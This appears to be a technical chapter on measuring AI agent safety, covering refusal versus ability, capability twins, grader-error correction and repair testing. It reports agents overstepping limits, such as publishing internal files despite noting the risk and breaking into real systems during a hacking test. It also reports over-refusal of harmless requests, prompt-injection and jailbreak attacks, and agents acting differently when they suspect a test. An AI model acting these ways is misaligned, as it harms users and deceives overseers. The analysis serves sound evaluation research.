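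## Splitting a safety score into refusal, judgement and ability

A low rate of harm can reflect caution or incompetence, as the comparison of phone-using agents showed. Evaluators therefore also have to explain the safety-test runs in which no harm occurred. For example, an agent asked to buy goods with a stolen card may refuse or get stuck on the payment form. Other tests give the agent a legitimate task that contains a hazard, such as a clean-up job in which one of the available commands would delete other people's files. In these tests, an agent can also avoid harm through judgement, by finding a safe way to do the work.

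### Harm as a product of two rates

With openly harmful requests, refusing is the right response and completing the task is the harm. Let r be the share of requests the agent refuses, and c the share it completes among the rest. If the refused runs cause no harm, the rate of harmful completion is

H = (1 − r) × c

Two invented agents can reach the same rate in different ways:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
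|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 75% | 20% |
| Completes, among the rest | 80% | 25% |
| Harmful completion | 20% | 20% |
| Harmful completion if ability rises to 90% | 22.5% | 72% |
| Harmful completion if refusals disappear | 80% | 25% |

Agent A's safety score depends on refusals and agent B's on incompetence. A more capable model would make B far more dangerous but hardly change A. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals) would make A, not B, far more dangerous.

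AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of harmful tasks with simulated tools, was an early test to report refusals beside harm. GPT-4o completed 48% to 55% of its harmful tasks, and 73% with a jailbreak, according to Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. *SafeArena* divides runs further, into four levels. People applied these to two agents' runs on the benchmark's 150 hand-written harmful tasks, with a kappa of 0.96:

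| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen-2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at once | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Refused after starting | 45.1% | 0.7% |
| Tried and failed | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| Completed the harmful task | 6.2% | 22.2% |
| Completed, among runs without a refusal | 17.2% | 22.4% |

Claude completed 16 percentage points fewer harmful tasks than Qwen. If Claude had refused as rarely as Qwen, it would have completed about 17% of them. If Qwen had refused as often as Claude, it would have completed about 8%. Refusals therefore account for 11 to 14 of the 16 points, though this estimate is approximate because the two agents attempted different sets of tasks. The refusals were also fragile, as Claude carried out all 49 of the refused requests that a person presented in a different way.

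The ability term depends on how completion is checked. *SafeArena* gives two harmful completion rates for GPT-4o, 34.7% and 22.8%, apparently because a language model judged the first and programs checked the second. GPT-4o refused 31.4% of requests, so it completed either 51% or 33% of the rest. Its completion rate on matching safe tasks was 34.4%, which makes the 33% figure more plausible, since there is no obvious reason why an agent would be much better at harmful tasks than at safe ones.

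### Refusing partway through

A refusal after the first few steps may come too late to prevent all harm. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, measure this with a harm progression score. They list the steps needed for each harmful task and label each step harmful or harmless. Let hₖ be 1 if step k is harmful and eₖ be 1 if the agent carried it out. The score is

HPS = Σ eₖhₖ / Σ hₖ

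An agent that carries out one of two harmful steps and then refuses scores 0.5. The researchers tested eight models on 375 harmful tasks with simulated tools. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Refused before acting | Refused after starting | Never refused | Harm progression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 57.1% | 23.7% | 0.137 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 72.3% | 2.1% | 25.6% | 0.242 |
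| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.2% | 0.8% | 84.0% | 0.789 |

Ma and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low score to its stopping partway through tasks. These refusals seem to have come early enough to prevent most of the harm, but they don't explain why GPT-5 scored lower than Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which refused about as often in total. If the scores are averages over all harmful tasks, GPT-5 carried out at most 58% of the harmful steps in the runs it never refused, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct carried out at least 86%. GPT-5 may have avoided the other steps deliberately or failed to complete them, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

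Refusal and ability can also affect each other. Some models refused more often on tasks that required more tool calls. The researchers attribute this to planning failures that looked like refusals, which would make an agent seem safer on harder tasks. When they told Qwen3-235B-Thinking which tool to use at each step, its refusal rate rose from 27.2% to 70.1%. They conclude that the effort of choosing tools had weakened its safety behaviour. Alternatively, the list of tools may have made the harmful purpose easier to recognise. The forecast of 72% for agent B may therefore be wrong, because it depends on refusals staying at 20% as ability improves.

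### Capability twins

A capability twin is a harmless version of a safety task that requires similar work. If an agent completes the twin but not the harmful task, inability is less likely to be the reason. *SafeArena* pairs a request to send a shop owner a blackmail message with a request to send a thank-you note through the same contact form. Its normalised safety score is the share of pairs in which the agent did not complete the harmful task, counting only pairs in which it completed the safe one.

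When each task is run only once, this score still rewards unreliability. An agent that never refuses and passes every task half the time would score 50%, because it would fail half of the harmful tasks by chance. This may be why Llama-3.2-90B, which refused 11.4% of requests, scored 34.0, slightly higher than the 31.7 scored by GPT-4o, which refused 31.4%.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V3AST-Bench*, reduce this problem by repeating each task. They pair 212 risky programming tasks with twins and run every task four times. A risky task counts only if the agent passes its twin all four times, and the agent fails it if any of the four risky runs causes harm. If E is the set of tasks that count, and zᵢₖ is 1 when run k of task i causes harm, the harm rate is

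ASR@4 = (1/|E|) Σ maxₖ zᵢₖ

where the sum covers the tasks in E. This is stricter than a rate per run. An agent that causes harm in 20% of runs, independently, would have a rate of 59%.

These are the results for four models in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness:

| Model | Passed the twin four times | Harm rate on those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 97.2% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 63.6% |
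| GLM-5.3 | 96.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.2% | 94.8% |

Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally able to do the twins, so ability is unlikely to explain the 39-point difference between them. The twins also prevent a misleading result for the weakest model, Qwen3.5-4B. If it had caused no harm on the tasks it couldn't do, its harm rate over all 212 tasks would have been about 52%, lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

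An agent may fail the harmless twin of a risky task because it can't do the work or because it refuses the request. Feng and colleagues exclude the task in both cases, so an agent that often refuses harmless work is tested on fewer tasks. A pass is less ambiguous, but an agent that then causes no harm on the risky task may have refused, found a safe solution or failed for an unrelated reason. The benchmark records whether the agent completed the risky task safely, but it counts an unfinished run as safe.

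*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) counts unnecessary refusals separately from correct refusals, safe completions, unsafe completions and inconclusive runs, such as those where a tool broke. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed unsafe requests in 4% of runs and Llama-3.3-70B in 7%. On matching harmless requests, Claude completed 74% and Llama 98%. Claude was slightly safer but completed far fewer harmless requests, which a harm rate alone would not show. The benchmark also reports over-refusal rates on these harmless requests of 16% for Claude and 9% for Llama. Llama's completion and over-refusal rates add up to 107%, so they apparently have different denominators and can't be treated as shares of the same runs.

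### Judgement on legitimate tasks

When a request is legitimate, an evaluator can't treat refusal as the safe answer. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 coding tasks of this kind. In one, the user wants to free disk space by dealing with one project's old files. A slower tool moves only those files, while a faster one empties a cache that other projects share. Claude Opus 4.6 used the slower tool and DeepSeek-R1 used the faster one. An agent that refused would also have failed, because a safe method was available.

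The 9,308 runs ended as follows:

| How the run ended | With harm | Without harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completed the task | 41.6% | 20.7% |
| The agent stopped because of the risk | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| The agent failed | 21.9% | 12.5%, including unnecessary refusals |

Inability offers much less protection here than it does with harmful requests. In about a third of the harmful runs, the agent caused damage without completing the task. Harm is a side effect of the work here rather than its goal, so the identity above doesn't apply. The 12.5% also combines two stages, because Hu and colleagues include 233 unnecessary refusals in it. In the other 929 runs, the agent simply failed.

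Ability still affects comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in about 69% of all runs and the older DeepSeek-V3 in about 54%. The benchmark's main measure excludes runs that ended in harmless failure or unnecessary refusal, which were more common with DeepSeek-V3. On that measure, the rates are 79.6% and 72.4%, so the apparent decline in safety is about half as large.

A language model also assigned a cause to each of the 6,015 harmful runs. One type of task had malicious instructions hidden in the project's files, another offered a risky shortcut, and the third contained warnings that the requested operation was unsafe.

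| Cause | Hidden instructions | Risky shortcuts | Warnings | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task | 35.9% | 82.8% | 37.3% | 47.7% |
| Followed injected instructions | 58.6% | 4.4% | 5.5% | 25.4% |
| Complied with a harmful operation | 4.3% | 10.2% | 55.3% | 25.1% |
| Gave unsafe advice | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Harmful runs | 2,282 | 1,449 | 2,284 | 6,015 |

"Misunderstood the task" means that the agent didn't work out the safe method or the relevant limit from the files. The overall share of each label depends on the mix of tasks, so a benchmark with more shortcut tasks would show more misunderstanding. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are rough. The shortcut tasks contained no malicious instructions, yet 64 harmful runs on them have the label "followed injected instructions". Human auditors agreed with 97.2% of a sample of the outcomes, but they did not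 check the causes.

Results on openly harmful requests are a poor guide to this kind of judgement. In the same study, Opus 4.6 complied with none of AgentHarm's harmful requests but caused harm in 54.7% of the coding runs that counted. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them alike. Agreement was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings. Some disagreement is expected if one benchmark mainly tests refusal and another tests judgement.

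Evaluators can isolate judgement by starting with tasks the agent can already do. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) added hazards to 40 desktop tasks its agent had completed, creating 45 new tasks with the same instructions and a safe method still available. The agent completed all 45, 28 safely and 17 unsafely, so inability does not explain the unsafe results. With so few tasks, the true unsafe rate could be anywhere from 25% to 52%. When a second model reviewed each action before it took effect, unsafe completions fell to 15, but safe completions did not increase. The reviewer seems to have stopped some unsafe work without helping the agent find the safe method.

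Judgement has at least two parts, recognising a risk and acting on it. In one run from *V3AST-Bench*, the user asked Kimi-K3 to make internal files downloadable without a login. The model wrote that this would expose sensitive data and that it should pause. It then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously and published the files. In another run with the same harness instruction, it stopped. The model's written reasoning in the first run may not reflect why it published the files, but it shows that the model mentioned the danger.

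The harness can change the harm rate a lot even when ability is constant. GLM-5.3 passed 96.2% of the twins in both Codex and the simpler Mini-SWE-agent, but its harm rate was 77.0% in Codex and 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent. Codex tells the model to keep going until the problem is solved, and Feng and colleagues suspect that such instructions weaken the decision to stop. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, since Kimi-K3's harm rate was only 4 points higher in Codex.

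Sometimes an agent judges a risk correctly but lacks the skill to contain it. In one task, an agent became suspicious of a program and tested it on copied files in a folder it called a "sandbox". The folder didn't restrict what the program could reach, and the program left ten junk files in the real workspace. More technical ability would have made this run safer.

### Hostile content on web pages

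A web agent can meet hostile content while doing a legitimate task. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied such runs using eight models on nine simulated websites. The agents engaged with hostile pop-ups in 52.4% of runs, but the attacker's goal was in effect at the end of only 17.1%.

The 35-point gap could come from judgement, if the agents recognised the problem and turned back, or from inability. The same agents completed only 61.9% of ordinary tasks when there was no hostile content. If the attacker's goals were equally hard and the agents pursued them to the end, the agents would have achieved them in about 32% of runs, so ordinary failure could account for some 20 of the 35 points. The gap may also include runs in which an agent achieved the goal and later undid it, because the final rate counts only goals still in effect at the end.

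It would also help to run a capability twin, in which the user openly asks for the same change to the website and the page has no hostile content. If the agent usually makes the change when asked, inability is a poor explanation for the gap. Either way, engagement should remain a separate measure because, as Huang and colleagues note, it can lead an agent to further hostile material.

### Is refusal the right unit?

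Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers are wrong to judge agents by refusals. Refusal suits chatbots because the harm is in the text, so withholding the text prevents it. The harm of an action depends on whether the user authorised it, so the wording of a command to delete an account doesn't show whether it is routine or disastrous. Refusal is also all-or-nothing, whereas a safe agent usually has to do the task while using no more authority than it needs.

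They propose three separate tests for an action:

- competence: it achieves what the user intended
- restraint: it stays within the authority the user granted
- resistance: it does not obey a malicious request or an injected instruction

An action is "aligned" if it passes all three. A score based only on refusing and complying misses restraint, because it treats an agent that completes a task using access to a single folder the same as one that uses access to the whole account. Li and Zhao also cite an experiment in which training a model to reject injected instructions made it less safe. The trained model carried out 78% of a set of disguised attacks. One of these attacks, which the original model refused, was a request to delete a user's account as part of a "QA test".

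Their criticism of the usual score is sound, but their replacement counts a correct refusal as a failure. If a user asks an agent to send a blackmail message, the agent fails the resistance test if it complies and the competence test if it refuses, because refusing doesn't achieve what the user intended. Under the formal definition, no response to a malicious request can be aligned.

They also overstate how little the model can know. They claim that what the model reads contains no information about authority, so training can't make its actions safe. But Hu and colleagues kept only tasks whose safe solution an agent could work out from the project's files, and agents sometimes found it. They missed it often enough that a system outside the model that blocks unauthorised actions is still worthwhile.

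Refusal is still the right response in at least two situations. The first is when the content itself is harmful, as Li and Zhao accept. Agents produce such content too, and a blackmail message is unacceptable even if the agent is limited to a single contact form. The second is when there is no authorised way to finish a task, as in some of the *V3AST-Bench* tasks, where stopping is the best available outcome. Evaluators should therefore keep refusal as a stage, record when it came and whether a safe alternative existed, and report harm and useful work separately.

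### When the test environment is also at fault

Some harmful runs have causes both inside and outside the agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

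The models' failure here was one of judgement, because they carried on when the evidence contradicted what they had been told. Refusal was not the obvious failure, since hacking a simulated target is a legitimate test, and the models had enough ability to do real damage. The misconfiguration was equally necessary for the outcome, since isolating the test would have prevented the break-ins. Presumably, a model that stopped when it saw signs of a real system would have prevented them too. Both errors are therefore decisive in the sense used earlier.

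An evaluator following the usual rule for infrastructure errors might exclude these runs and lose the evidence about the models. Blaming only the models would leave the network fault in place for the next test. Isolating the network would prevent the damage but leave the models' behaviour unchanged, and in an isolated test the same actions might count as solving the challenge. To test the models' behaviour, evaluators could replay the runs in an isolated copy that contains the same signs of a real system and measure how often the models stop.

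### Suspicion of being tested

An agent that suspects it is being tested may decide differently about whether to refuse a task. Feng and colleagues write that it may put completion ahead of safety if it thinks evaluators are measuring its performance, or refuse work it could have done safely if it thinks they are measuring safety. They raise this as a limitation of their benchmark and don't measure either effect.

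Suspecting a test could change an agent's score substantially. Suppose agent A refuses 75% of harmful requests in the test but would refuse only 40% if it didn't suspect it was being tested. If it still completed 80% of the requests it didn't refuse, its rate of harmful completion in ordinary use would be 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%, compared with 20% in the test.

An agent may refuse a risky task because it looks staged, and the score would count that refusal as evidence of safety. Capability twins wouldn't reveal this, because a harmless twin gives the agent little reason to suspect a safety test, so the agent may still pass it. Evaluators can report refusal rates separately for runs in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test, but an agent may not write down its suspicions, and the tasks that arouse suspicion may also be the most obviously harmful. A better comparison uses two versions of the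 same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the refusal rate differs between them, some of the measured refusal is a response to signs of a test.

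## Turning diagnoses into stage shares and testing them by repair

A statement such as "40% of failures are planning failures" is a count of individual diagnoses, so it depends on what the evaluator counts. *Aegis*, a 2025 study of failures in how agents interact with their environments, analyzed 142 failed runs. Annotators assigned one category to the first failed subtask in each run, ignoring errors that the agent corrected and that didn't affect the outcome. Each run therefore counts once, and the shares add up to 100%. The runs came from five sets of tasks and three models, so each combination had fewer than ten runs on average, too few to calculate separate shares.

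When some diagnoses are unresolved, the evaluator should report a stage's share of all failures as a range, because the unresolved failures may differ from the rest. For example, if 100 failures include 40 planning errors, 45 other errors and 15 unresolved cases, planning accounts for 47% of the resolved failures, but its share of all failures could be between 40% and 55%.

### Why grading errors do not cancel out

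Graders that often misdiagnose single runs can still help identify which agent causes the most failures across many runs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues counted how often GPT-4o attributed a failure to each member of the Magentic-One team in the long runs of Who&When. The whole-log, step-by-step and binary-search procedures all attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as the human labels did, and two of the three also matched the labels' top two agents. The researchers conclude that these procedures work better for aggregate statistics than for diagnosing single runs.

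But this test is easy to pass, because finding the largest share is easier than estimating shares accurately. A grader that attributed every failure to the web-browsing agent would also have ranked it first, while giving it a share of 100%.

Even random grading errors distort the stage shares. Suppose planning causes half of an agent's failures, and a grader names the right stage 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four stages at random. The grader will label 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35% of failures as planning. Grading more runs makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true share of 50%.

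Errors of this kind shrink large shares and inflate small ones without changing their order. Systematic errors can also change the order. If planning causes 40% of failures and checking 35%, a grader that mistakes a third of planning failures for checking failures will report 27% for planning and 48% for checking. A grader that favours early steps, as GPT-4o did on the longer airline runs, would presumably attribute too many failures to planning.

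### Correcting a share with hand labels

An evaluator can estimate a grader's errors by labelling a sample of failures by hand. Two rates are needed. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of true planning failures that the grader labels as planning. Specificity, q₀, is the share of other failures that it correctly labels as something else. If θ is the true planning share and p is the share the grader reports, then

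p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the planning failures the grader catches, and the second is the other failures it mislabels as planning. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a grader labels 50% of failures as planning failures. It catches 70% of the true planning failures and correctly labels 80% of the others as not planning. The planning share, corrected for the grader's errors, is (0.5 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 60%. If 600 of 1,000 failures are planning failures, the grader catches 420 of them and mislabels 80 of the other 400, for a total of 500, which matches the original 50%.

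This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to scores from language-model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives its sampling distribution. In both papers, the grader chooses between two labels.

With several stages, the two rates become a table. Let Mⱼₖ be the probability that the grader answers stage j when the true stage is k. Then pⱼ = Σₖ Mⱼₖθₖ for every stage j, or in matrix form

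p = Mθ, so θ = M⁻¹p

Here is a three-stage version of the same example:

| Grader's answer | True perception | True planning | True tool use | Reported share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 60% | 10% | 10% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Planning | 20% | 70% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Tool use | 20% | 20% | 70% | 32.5% | 25% |

The full table matters when the grader confuses some pairs of stages more than others. If the grader correctly ruled out planning in 90% of tool-use failures but only 60% of perception failures, its specificity for planning would depend on the mix of the two, so a specificity measured on one agent would be wrong for another with a different mix.

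The table also needs more hand labels. If perception causes 15% of failures, a random sample of 100 failures will contain only about 15 for estimating the whole perception column. If the grader gives almost the same answers for two stages, such as planning and checking in runs that loop, the equations can't separate them, and the evaluator should merge the stages and report their combined share.

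These corrections move the grader's results towards the hand labels. Where annotators disagree about the stage, the corrected share only estimates what they would have reported if they had read every run.

### When the grader is close to chance

The denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the true stage. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. If q₀ and q₁ are both 55%, J is 0.1, so a two-point error in the reported share becomes a 20-point error in the corrected share. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists better-than-random grading as a condition for using the formula.

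The correction can also give an impossible result. If the grader in the example had labelled only 15% of failures as planning, the corrected share would be −10%. This can happen by chance when the true share is near zero, or because the error rates came from runs unlike the ones being graded.

Even with a fairly good grader, the correction adds a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a developer picks 100 failures at random and labels them by hand, finding 60 planning failures, of which the grader catches 42. It clears 32 of the other 40. The grader then labels 400 further failures and calls 200 of them planning. The developer could now estimate the planning share in four ways:

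| Estimate | Planning share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's 400 labels, uncorrected | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| Grader's 400 labels, corrected | 60% | 40% to 80% |
| The 100 hand labels alone | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| Hand labels and grader combined | 60% | 51% to 69% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it does not contain 60%. The corrected interval is twice as wide as the one from the hand labels alone, because it depends on two error rates that the same 100 labels estimate only roughly. Grading thousands more runs would barely narrow it.

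The last row instead uses the sample to estimate how often a run is a planning failure given the grader's label. The hand labels confirmed 42 (84%) of the 50 runs that the grader called planning, and identified 18 (36%) of the 50 that it called something else as planning failures too. The grader called half of the 400 graded runs planning, so the estimated planning share is 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 36% = 60%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes an estimator of this form, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines a closely related one, PPI++. If the grader's labels are uninformative, the two rates are about equal and the estimate remains usable because it relies on the hand labels.

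In this example, grading 400 runs narrowed the interval about as much as 22 more hand labels would have. Those labels would take 11 hours of reading at half an hour each, so the grader may be worth running. But a developer who only wants the shares and has a random sample of hand labels should start with those labels.

The Rogan–Gladen formula is more useful when the hand labels are not a random sample of the failures in question. An evaluator might label extra perception failures because they are rare, or reuse labels from an earlier agent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes choosing the mix of cases in the hand-labelled sample to narrow the interval. In the example, uncertainty about the 70% contributes about twice as much variance as uncertainty about the 80%, so adding known planning failures to the sample would narrow the interval most.

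*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the correction in use. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar ones and rejected 91 of the 94 others, so J was high, at 0.84. To compute intervals, the researchers repeatedly resampled both the error rates and the papers. They resampled whole papers because comments on the same paper are not independent. They applied the error rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human comments, which the labelled sample lacked. They call the assumption that the rates also hold for those pairs plausible but untested. A developer who reuses a grader's error rates on a new agent makes the same assumption.

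### How many failures a share needs

A share has sampling error even if every diagnosis is right. In the computer-use audit, execution and grounding accounted for 17 of 122 genuine failures, or 13.9%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 21%. The audit's two largest stages differed by 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −11 to +19. If two stages had observed shares of 40% and 30%, an evaluator would need roughly 265 failures for the interval around the difference to exclude zero. Having a good chance of detecting a true difference of that size would take about twice as many.

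These calculations assume that the failures are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 tasks five times each, every run fails, and the planning labels of two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the estimated planning share is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, so the 100 failures carry about as much information as 33 from different tasks. The margin around a 40% share grows from about 10 percentage points to about 17. The evaluator can account for this correlation by resampling whole tasks, as the study of reviewers did with papers.

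Repeated runs are still necessary, because a single run is a poor guide to how an agent fails at a task. Luan and colleagues reran 536 failed web tasks three times from the beginning. A language model judged that only 68% of the reruns reproduced the original failure, with the same kind of error in the same place. All three reruns did so for 41% of the tasks. Plain reruns seldom repaired these failures, so most of the reruns that did not match must have failed differently. A developer who ran each task once might plan a repair around a fault that seldom recurs.

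If the total number of runs is fixed, using more tasks gives a more precise overall share, while running each task more times shows which faults persist. Three to five runs per task is a reasonable compromise.

### Comparing two agents

Shares describe only the failures, so they can rise as an agent improves. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Planning failures | 30 | 12 |
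| Tool-use failures | 30 | 8 |
| All failures | 60 | 20 |
| Planning share of failures | 50% | 60% |

Planning accounts for a larger share of agent B's failures than of agent A's, although B makes fewer than half as many planning errors. To compare the agents' planning, the evaluator should use planning failures per task attempted, which are 30% for A and 12% for B.

The agents also fail different tasks. B's 20 failures are probably among the harder tasks, which may need more planning. Agent A might also fail at planning on 60% of those 20 tasks, and then the difference in shares would come from the tasks, not the agents. Comparing only the tasks that both agents failed may not fully solve this, because with one run each, luck partly decides which tasks those are.

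For a fairer comparison, the evaluator keeps every task and averages over repeated runs. If an agent fails a task in three of five runs, twice at planning and once at tool use, the task contributes 0.4 to the agent's planning failure rate and 0.2 to its tool-use failure rate. The evaluator averages these contributions over all tasks and compares the agents task by task. An agent that often fails early still has fewer chances to fail late, so a low tool-use failure rate does not prove that it uses tools well.

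Grader errors may differ between agents too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one labelled sample for several models requires the grader to err at the same rates on all of them. Suppose a grader labels half of agent A's failures and half of agent B's as planning failures. If its error rates on A match the earlier example, A's true share is 60%. If B writes less reasoning, the grader might catch only 60% of B's planning failures while correctly labelling 90% of its other failures as not planning, and B's true share would be 80%. Each agent therefore needs its own hand-labelled sample.

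### Repairing a run and repairing an agent

Developers can test a diagnosis by acting on it and seeing whether that helps. They can either give the agent feedback on a failed run and let it retry the same task, or change the agent and test it on held-out tasks, which played no part in the diagnosis or the repair. Only the second method tests a stage share, because a share is supposed to predict which change will help on new tasks.

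Both need to be compared with repair attempts that take the same effort but use no diagnosis. *One Readout, Many Repairs* (2026) measures the share of failures recovered within a fixed number of attempts, and counts effort as the time before the first attempt plus the time to generate, run and replay each attempt. If a diagnosis takes as long as two untargeted attempts, one targeted attempt should be compared with three untargeted ones.

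Few results meet this standard:

| Repair | Reported result | Result of untargeted retries |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from *AgentDebug* | 26% relative rise in task success | None in the abstract |
| Feedback from AgenTracer | Gains of 4.8% to 14.2% over three rounds | None reported |
| Repair instruction tested by Luan and colleagues | 20.2% of failures repaired in one attempt | 6.9% in up to three attempts |
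| Diagnosis after the run in *AgentTether* (2026) | 60.2% of tasks repaired | 43.1% |

AgentDebug, whose taxonomy appeared earlier, isolates the root cause of a failure and gives the agent corrective feedback. Its 26% average gain across household, web-research and shopping tasks is relative, so it could mean a rise from 50% to 63% or from 20% to about 25%. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the diagnosis, because there is no figure for how much the agent would improve by simply retrying.

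Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave three multi-agent systems AgenTracer's written reasoning about their failed runs and let them retry for three rounds. The smallest gain was OWL's on GAIA, and the largest was MaAS's on mathematics problems. Retries alone could produce similar gains. For example, a system that passes 60% of tasks and has a 10% chance of passing each failed task on each retry would gain 40 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 11 percentage points in three rounds if it kept its earlier passes.

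As a partial control, the experiment gave two general feedback methods, Self-Refine and CRITIC, the same three rounds, with GPT-4.1 writing the feedback. Neither helped as much as AgenTracer, and with CRITIC, MaAS's score on GAIA was 5.5% lower by the third round. These results make luck a less likely explanation, but bad feedback can do worse than no feedback, so beating these methods does not show that AgenTracer would beat a plain retry. AgenTracer was also trained on runs from GAIA and MATH, which may have made its feedback better on those benchmarks than it would be on unfamiliar tasks.

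*AgentTether* shows how much a retry arm can change the estimated benefit of a diagnosis. Of 123 tasks from retail, airline and banking services, blind retries repaired 53 and retries guided by a diagnosis repaired 74, so the diagnosis added 21 repairs, or 17 percentage points. Without the retry arm, all 74 repairs would have been attributed to the diagnosis. On the retail tasks, blind retries repaired 23 of 26, leaving only three for a diagnosis to improve. Telling the agent the checker's verdict led to 48 repairs, five fewer than blind retries. Combining the diagnosis with intervention during the run raised the total to 85.

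In the experiment by Luan and colleagues, the targeted repair beat complete reruns on all three systems tested, with fewer attempts. But a language model first read every step of the run to find the suspicious one, and the attempt count doesn't include that work.

How much a diagnosis helps may also depend on how many repair attempts are available. In *RESKILL* (2026), which repairs written guidance for agents, patching the guidance directly was often competitive for the first one or two rounds, because many failures came from an obvious surface error. Recording which explanation each repair had targeted helped more in later rounds, when a failed repair could rule out an explanation.

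### Held-out tests of a repaired agent

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a share. Its system, ContextEvo, looks for failures in how the harness manages context, meaning what information reaches the model, how long it stays there and who shares it. The system compares failed with successful runs, and in unclear cases it edits the context at one decision to see whether the model's next action improves. It then changes the harness but not the model.

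With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, held-out scores rose on all three benchmarks after two rounds of changes. They went from 40.4% to 45.0% on long terminal tasks, from 72.3% to 75.4% on software engineering, and from 82.7% to 85.7% on web research. The software engineering gain is two tasks out of 65, and the web research gain is three out of 98.

With GPT-5.6-Luna, one round raised the held-out terminal score from 29.2% to 33.7% but lowered software engineering from 18.5% to 15.4% and web research from 39.8% to 33.7%. After the second round, the score on the full web-research set was 42.0%, up from 37.9% at the start. Of the seven additional correct answers, six were to questions used in developing the changes and only one was to a held-out question.

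ContextEvo did not compare its repairs with an equal amount of untargeted work, such as the same number of harness edits made without a diagnosis. The closest comparison was a repair aimed at a different component, in which the researchers used the same development tasks to write reusable skills for the agent. With those skills, the agent's score across all 46 terminal tasks fell from 41.7% to 37.0%, while one round of context changes raised it to 44.8%. The agent with the context changes also used fewer tokens per run than the original, so longer runs don't explain its gain.

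Another experiment shows why repairs must be tested on held-out tasks. Removing the replay check from ContextEvo raised its score on the development tasks from 47.0% to 48.6% but lowered its score on the held-out tasks from 43.1% to 35.3%, below the unrepaired agent's 40.4%. With 26 held-out tasks, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but a developer who looked only at the development tasks would have chosen the version that made the agent worse.

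Repairs can also break tasks that used to pass. *DAAF* (2026), which attributes failures to editable parts of a system instead of steps in a run, reports that its repairs recovered 62.65% of failures on held-out telecom tasks and broke 3.23% of the tasks that had passed. At these rates, the pass rate of an agent that passes 80% of tasks would rise by about 10 percentage points, but an agent that already passes more than about 95% would get worse.

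A higher score still does not confirm that the blamed stage was the problem, because a planning repair might raise it by making the agent check its results more often. The developer should diagnose the new failures and check whether planning failures per attempt have fallen. An unchanged score is as ambiguous as a replay that still fails.

The test also has to use the agent that the developer will deploy. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) compared two ways of choosing one correction for each of 60 failures by Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks. Both used the same list of candidates, but one chose with trial runs by the 7B agent itself and the other with trial runs by the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The gain in success rate was 25 percentage points lower when the 14B model's trial runs were used. In one run, the best correction for the 7B model was going to the fridge at step 0. For the 14B model,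 which already succeeded from step 0 without help, it was going to the fridge at step 20.

Retrained versions of an agent were even worse at choosing corrections for the original. After one round of training on successful repairs, their choices gave up 55 to 60 points of the possible gain, because they showed little preference between corrections that made a large difference to the original's performance. A developer who has repaired one stage should therefore measure the shares again before choosing the next repair.
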